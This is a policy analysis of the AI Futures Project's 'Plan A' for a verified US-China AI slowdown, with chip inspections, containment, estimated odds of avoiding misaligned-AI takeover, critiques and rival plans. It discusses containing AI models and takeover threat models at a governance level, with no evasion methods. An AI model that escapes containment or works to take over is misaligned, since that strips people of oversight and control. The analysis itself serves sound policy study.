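In the plan, training resumes in 2030 under rules that most of the world has accepted. Companies publish nearly all their research, but not the weights of their best models (the numbers a model learns in training). Governments gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, and use those AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. According to Astral Codex Ten, safety during this pause depends mainly on containment. Guards search people who enter and leave the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

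| Year | Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes an agreement and China accepts | An American president will give up a lead, and China fears losing the race more than it fears inspectors |
| 2029 | Companies declare their chips and stop training | Records and satellites can find nearly all chips, and devices can tell training from ordinary use |
| 2030 | Companies publish their research | Openness slows the race more than it helps a secret project |
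| 2030–2035 | Governments raise the ceiling together | Regulators can measure capability and agree on each rise |
| 2034 | Each country has data centres where its rival could seize them | The owner would destroy its chips before losing them |
| 2035 | Everyone pauses at the level of top experts | People can recognise that level, and containment works on such AIs |
| 2040 | Regulators relax the limits and people hand some power to AIs | Researchers have made AI trustworthy, and can tell that they have |

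Most of these steps depend on the ones before them. If China refuses to sign, the steps in the other six rows hardly matter, but a mistake about 2035 would leave the chip records intact.

The second row has the most evidence, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But finding chips is only useful if a country cannot do much with the ones it hides. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a country with 1.5% of its chips hidden would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage from them. The team's model of a secret Chinese project gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so the project has one two-hundredth of the computing power used for research. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every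 eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the project would make up that difference in about five years.

This check is crude. A secret project could take less time because it need not match the whole industry, or more because finding better algorithms usually takes large experiments. Still, the estimate of more than a decade seems to hold only if algorithms improve much more slowly than in recent years. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress by having companies improve their models mainly with more computing power.

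The economic figures look much less reliable. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and each adult receives a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 that year and about $1 million in 2035. Astral Codex Ten gave the dividend as $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto advises anyone who quotes the plan's numbers to note which version they used, and its authors call the numbers uncertain. Errors in these figures would do limited harm, because inspectors could count chips whatever the size of the dividend, though a smaller dividend might reduce public support for the agreement.

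### Testing a policy by writing its story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an AI Futures Project essay that predates the plan's release, explains why the group writes policy as a story. It argues that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a concrete, plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any government or company is ignoring its own interests for no good reason. If nobody can write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

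One example in the essay is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the 2027 scenario, an American company is using an AI it does not fully trust to speed up its research fifty-fold, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or shut the system down and lose its lead. The law may have prevented some reckless releases earlier, but it barely affects this decision. The group accepts that someone more worried about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which courts still work and the law helps. The two sides would then at least know that they disagree more about the future than about the law.

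The method also exposed a mistake in the group's draft. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this part, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme for Covid vaccines, to an earlier year in the story. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

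According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is slightly less optimistic, finding that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides trust to check sensitive information without revealing it. On these estimates, work would have to start in about 2026 or 2027 for an agreement in 2029.

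The Oxford researchers reached much the same conclusion without a scenario, by ordinary technical analysis, and so did MacAskill and Moorhouse when they looked at which preparations take longest. The scenario's advantage was that its authors had to check one part of their plan against another.

The group concedes several drawbacks. A writer who has worked through a story in detail may become more confident while remaining confused about whatever the story skipped. Readers may argue over minor details because a story doesn't show which ones matter. The group thinks the biggest risk is anchoring, where planners fix on one path even though their best guess about the future is still unlikely to come true. It recommends outside reviewers, several scenarios, and policies that would also work in other futures. All three are sensible, but only the last would protect a government that had read just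 one scenario.

Passing the test also proves little, as the group says. It shows that a plan might work, which is a reason to consider the plan but not to adopt it.

Much of the detail in Plan A may never reach the people who would use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects most people who discuss the plan not to read it, and to reduce it to a few points such as slowing AI down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. Its authors chose not to write an executive summary because they saw working things out step by step as the whole point. The pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1 wrote one anyway, titled *Executive summary*, and the authors released their own one-page policy summary in September.

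### The authors' own odds

Plan A has four main alternatives. The United States could sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra time for safety work (Plan B), let its leading company give up part of its lead for safety (Plan C), or race (Plan D). The world could also halt frontier progress for at least a few years (Plan S). Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how most of these would turn out if a government attempted them from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen. Hamamoto reproduces the figures. Plan C+ is a stronger form of Plan C that adds domestic regulation.

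| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage, including physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% for all forms of Plan B |
| C+, domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, spend the lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D, race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

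Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Taken at face value, the numbers give people a reason to spend a year on a plan they expect to fail. If publishing the plan moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 0.47 percentage points. That is a large effect for six authors and their helpers, but it depends entirely on estimates that nobody can check and on the assumption that publishing the plan helps at all.

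The figures also suggest that officials who reject the treaty should still want part of the plan. Moving from Plan D to C+ raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 20 percentage points, compared with 47 for moving to Plan A. Domestic regulation would therefore bring over two-fifths of the benefit without any agreement with China, and the authors think it is more likely to happen. They published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August 2026.

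Anyone adopting only part of Plan A would have to choose that part carefully. Chip records and research on verification would help with almost any later policy, but open research is useful only once both countries have signed, because a country that published its algorithms on its own would help its rivals and get nothing in return.

### Objections to Plan A

Many readers object that the scenario mixes what its authors hope for with what they expect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare that the scenario "assumes the government does what we recommend". Other countries and companies are supposed to behave as they really would. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

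The authors defend the plan by noting that they labelled it a recommendation and published their low odds of its happening. Astral Codex Ten adds that the plan should serve as a minimum standard, so that a politician who prefers something else has to explain where it leads and why it is better. That is a fair use for an unlikely plan. But Friedman is right about the test. The authors asked whether China would sign, whether smugglers would hide chips and whether companies would cheat, but they did not apply the same test to the government that has to go first. A president already willing to act could learn a good deal from their results about what to do, but the results include very little about how to get such a president.

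In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, private companies keep training frontier models. A reader of the announcement asked why the government would not nationalise the companies if it were convinced that superintelligence was near and the public disliked them. The reader pointed to the government's broad emergency powers over industry and some precedents for nationalisation. The objection is plausible, and the group should have found this gap with its own method. Nationalisation might leave the chip inspections much as they are, but it would undermine the rules on open research, because a government is less likely than a company to let rivals read its papers.

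Even a willing government would have to keep the agreement going. Friedman cites the authors' estimate of a roughly 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 6% a year, and an agreement made in 2029 has slightly less than an even chance of lasting intact until 2040. Astral Codex Ten compares the agreement with arms control, where the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left.

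To prepare for a collapse of the agreement, the plan would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep the Americans from getting them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. It would have to work quickly and on both sides, in a crisis that nobody could fully rehearse.

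If the agreement failed, the world could be worse off than without a deal. The researcher Tom Davidson compares the new data centres to dry tinder, because they would let an intelligence explosion go much faster once the agreement broke down. Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author, accepts that building them makes sense only under certain conditions. In hardlyworking1's summary, secret projects must be a serious concern, and both verification and the destruction of the chips must be reliable. If these three conditions were independent and each 80% likely, there would be about a 50% chance that all of them held. Larsen has at least stated his assumptions, which drafters of advance plans seldom do.

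Another criticism, made in the forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the agreement would not constrain later bargaining as real agreements do. The account given by Plan A's authors lends this some support. Countries would let each other see their research, and if one disliked what another was doing, they would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The Allied agreement on Germany had a similar weakness, which let France block the central agencies. Plan A specifies exactly who must declare chips, but is much vaguer about what happens when one government wants to raise the ceiling and the other refuses.

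Open research may be the hardest provision to reverse. Reversibility is one of the plan's four principles, and it is why the plan favours computing power over new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm after others have read it. A reader pointed out that publishing all research conflicts with this principle. Governments could later stop requiring publication, but secret projects could still use everything already published. If researchers found a method that needed much less computing power, the chip controls might fail as well.

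The paper replies that secrecy has its own dangers. If outsiders can see how companies train their models, it becomes much harder to build in a hidden loyalty to a company or a president, and companies have less reason to race for algorithms they cannot keep to themselves. The paper also proposes keeping the weights private, partly so that criminals cannot remove a model's safeguards. These are good reasons to let inspectors see the research, but weaker reasons to show it to everybody from the first year. Access could start with a narrower group and governments could widen it later, which would keep more options available.

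Other readers worry about what happens if AI progress stalls instead. Astral Codex Ten printed a question about the downsides of preparing for superintelligence if it doesn't come soon, and hardlyworking1 wanted more discussion of slower progress. The essay that introduced the plan partly concedes the point, saying that if AI is merely on course for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, its author is wrong about everything and the question hardly matters. That dismisses the problem too quickly. A government that never saw rapid progress would probably never sign, and would lose nothing. But the plan could do harm if two governments signed after a few alarming years, progress then slowed on its own, and a large inspection system went on restricting useful AI. Plan A could address this with a fixed review date, which would work better than one tied to a capability that might never arrive,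 as the seabed mining treaty showed.

The complaint about surveillance is easier to answer, at least for now. Some critics called the chip controls an Orwellian dystopia, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes. Inspectors would begin with companies that had spent about $100 million on chips and would later account for holdings worth about $18 million, far more than anyone has at home. But if dangerous AI ever needed only a university's computers, governments would have to inspect far more people or give up the controls. The authors recognise this, which is one reason they want to finish within a decade or so.

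### Other kinds of plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is even more exact in places. It contains the full text of an example treaty, with commentary. The treaty would ban training with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. This chip threshold is much lower than Plan A's 2,800 because the institute wants to stop progress towards superintelligence instead of managing it. DeepSeek's V3 would have exceeded the training limit, although it fell well below the European threshold.

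A fixed limit has the same problem that European regulators met. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then in about 27 months developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and lets a technical body revise the thresholds. Banning research is much more intrusive than counting chips, and harder to check. By the document's own account, the agreement would give up the American lead, might expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

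The treaty is close to what Plan A calls Plan S and views with some sympathy. According to hardlyworking1, Plan A's position is that the choice between the two depends on how long an agreement would last and whether more capable AI would help with safety research. Halting is preferable if the agreement is expected to be stable, but if it is expected to collapse within ten years, it makes more sense to use the time. The two plans share most of the assumptions that sceptics reject, so evidence that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on anything counts against both.

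In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that would work without a treaty. They argue that any country close to superintelligence threatens the others, whether or not it can control the system. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first with covert operations to degrade its training runs and, if necessary, with attacks on its data centres. If every country expects this, none will try to get ahead. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the world is already approaching it.

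This strategy does not require two suspicious governments to sign anything, but they still have to agree on what would provoke an attack. A dangerous training run is harder to recognize than a nuclear strike because it may look like an ordinary run, and much of the progress may come from algorithms, which bombing cannot destroy. If the threshold is vague, one country may attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Plan A makes a similar criticism of its own Plan B, in which the rivals move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage and the president eventually has to choose between handing power to AIs and going to war.

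RAND has mostly tried to prepare officials for decisions without prescribing what they should decide. In 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described five national security problems that advanced AI might cause, including a sudden military advantage for one country and AI systems that act on their own. They suggested judging any strategy by how well it deals with all five. RAND also runs exercises in which participants play senior American officials. In one, they respond to a wave of cyberattacks without knowing at first that AI agents are responsible. RAND's European branch has called for shared definitions of a loss-of-control incident and agreed thresholds for escalating one. This work should remain relevant for different kinds of AI. Its usefulness will depend on whether somebody pays for the staff and equipment shown to be missing in the exercises, which nobody did in time after the Hurricane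 Pam exercise.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is less prone to anchoring on one path because it wrote five scenarios and looked for policies that would work in all of them. It ended with twenty options. In one scenario, progress levels off because businesses find AI slow to install and investors stop paying for ever larger training facilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has five scenarios, ranging up to a "take-off" in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. A policy that works in all five scenarios is much safer than one written for a single scenario, but it is also likely to be modest, since anything drastic enough for a take-off would be hard to justify if progress had levelled off.

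The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, used a similar filter to choose 23 recommendations on AI that automates AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists the criteria, which include that a policy must be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated research proves unlikely, must not disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and must not create a regulator that is easy to misuse. Many of the recommendations name an agency and a task. For example, the Commerce Department's export control bureau should track sales of American chips, and several agencies should agree on how to protect model weights from theft and test the measures in a government facility. The recommendations are similar in spirit to Radical Optionality, but they assign more of the tasks to particular agencies.

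| Plan | Most detailed provisions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2040: Plan A | Numerical triggers, inspection procedures and a timetable | How governments settle disputes over raising the ceiling |
| The institute's draft treaty | Numerical limits in a full legal text | How anyone would decide that superintelligence was safe to build |
| Deterrence strategy | Principles and a rough order of escalation | Which project would justify an attack |
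| RAND's preparedness work | Rehearsals and proposed emergency procedures | What long-term policy to adopt |
| Centre for Future Generations | A list of separate policy options | Measures that suit only one future |
| Institute for Progress | Tasks for named agencies | The terms of any agreement with China |

The plans with the most exact provisions also require the most from powerful governments. Judging by how early rules for other technologies fared, that is a bad sign for Plan A and a worse one for the treaty. The same record favours the two think tanks' lists, but a government that adopted every item on either list would still have no way to respond to a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

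### Signs of influence

Some officials have evidently paid attention to the people behind Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) says that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the same group's earlier forecast. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Neither fact shows that anyone in government has used the plan, because *AI 2027* contains no detailed programme and senators ignore the advice of many witnesses.

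Two agreements that September were a little like parts of the AI plans. On the 25th, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios and Reuters reported. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press.

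The dialogue resembles the start of Plan A, in which an American president approaches China about superintelligence, but many people had suggested such talks before July 2026. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed an official dialogue on military AI that would build on what the two countries had agreed about AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024. Two months later, a United Nations (2025) brief described verification through computing power. Officials could have taken the idea from any of these or from ordinary diplomacy, since rival powers often set up a channel for accidents. The September announcement included none of the distinctive parts of Plan A, which are declarations of chips, foreign inspectors in data centres, and open research.

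The name of the talks is slightly stronger evidence of the plans' influence. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the U.S. government used "superintelligence", a term that researchers and AI companies had used for years. Its use of the term probably means it has absorbed some of the ideas behind these plans, but doesn't show which plan, if any, the term came from.

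The accord has even less in common with Plan A. It is voluntary, applies only to American companies and does not slow development. Outside evaluation was already part of the European code of practice and the companies' own policies, which were closer models for the accord. Plan A's influence would be more plausible if the accord had borrowed one of the plan's more unusual features, such as publishing algorithms.

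Similarity between two plans is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Hendrycks complained that *AI 2040* had described mutually assured compute destruction without mentioning mutual assured AI malfunction, although he had raised the matter with the team beforehand. Both ideas adapt the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, so either group could have reached its version alone. It is hard to tell where an idea came from even when both texts are public and their writers can be asked, so a press release is weak evidence that a plan influenced a government's decision. Briefing papers and drafts would be better evidence, but governments rarely publish them within months.

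Verification is the part of the dialogue that a plan could most easily affect. The Institute for Progress recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures, which would give diplomats something specific to negotiate. Some non-governmental money has already gone towards verification. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that its writer, who also helped write Plan A, recently recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology the plan would need.
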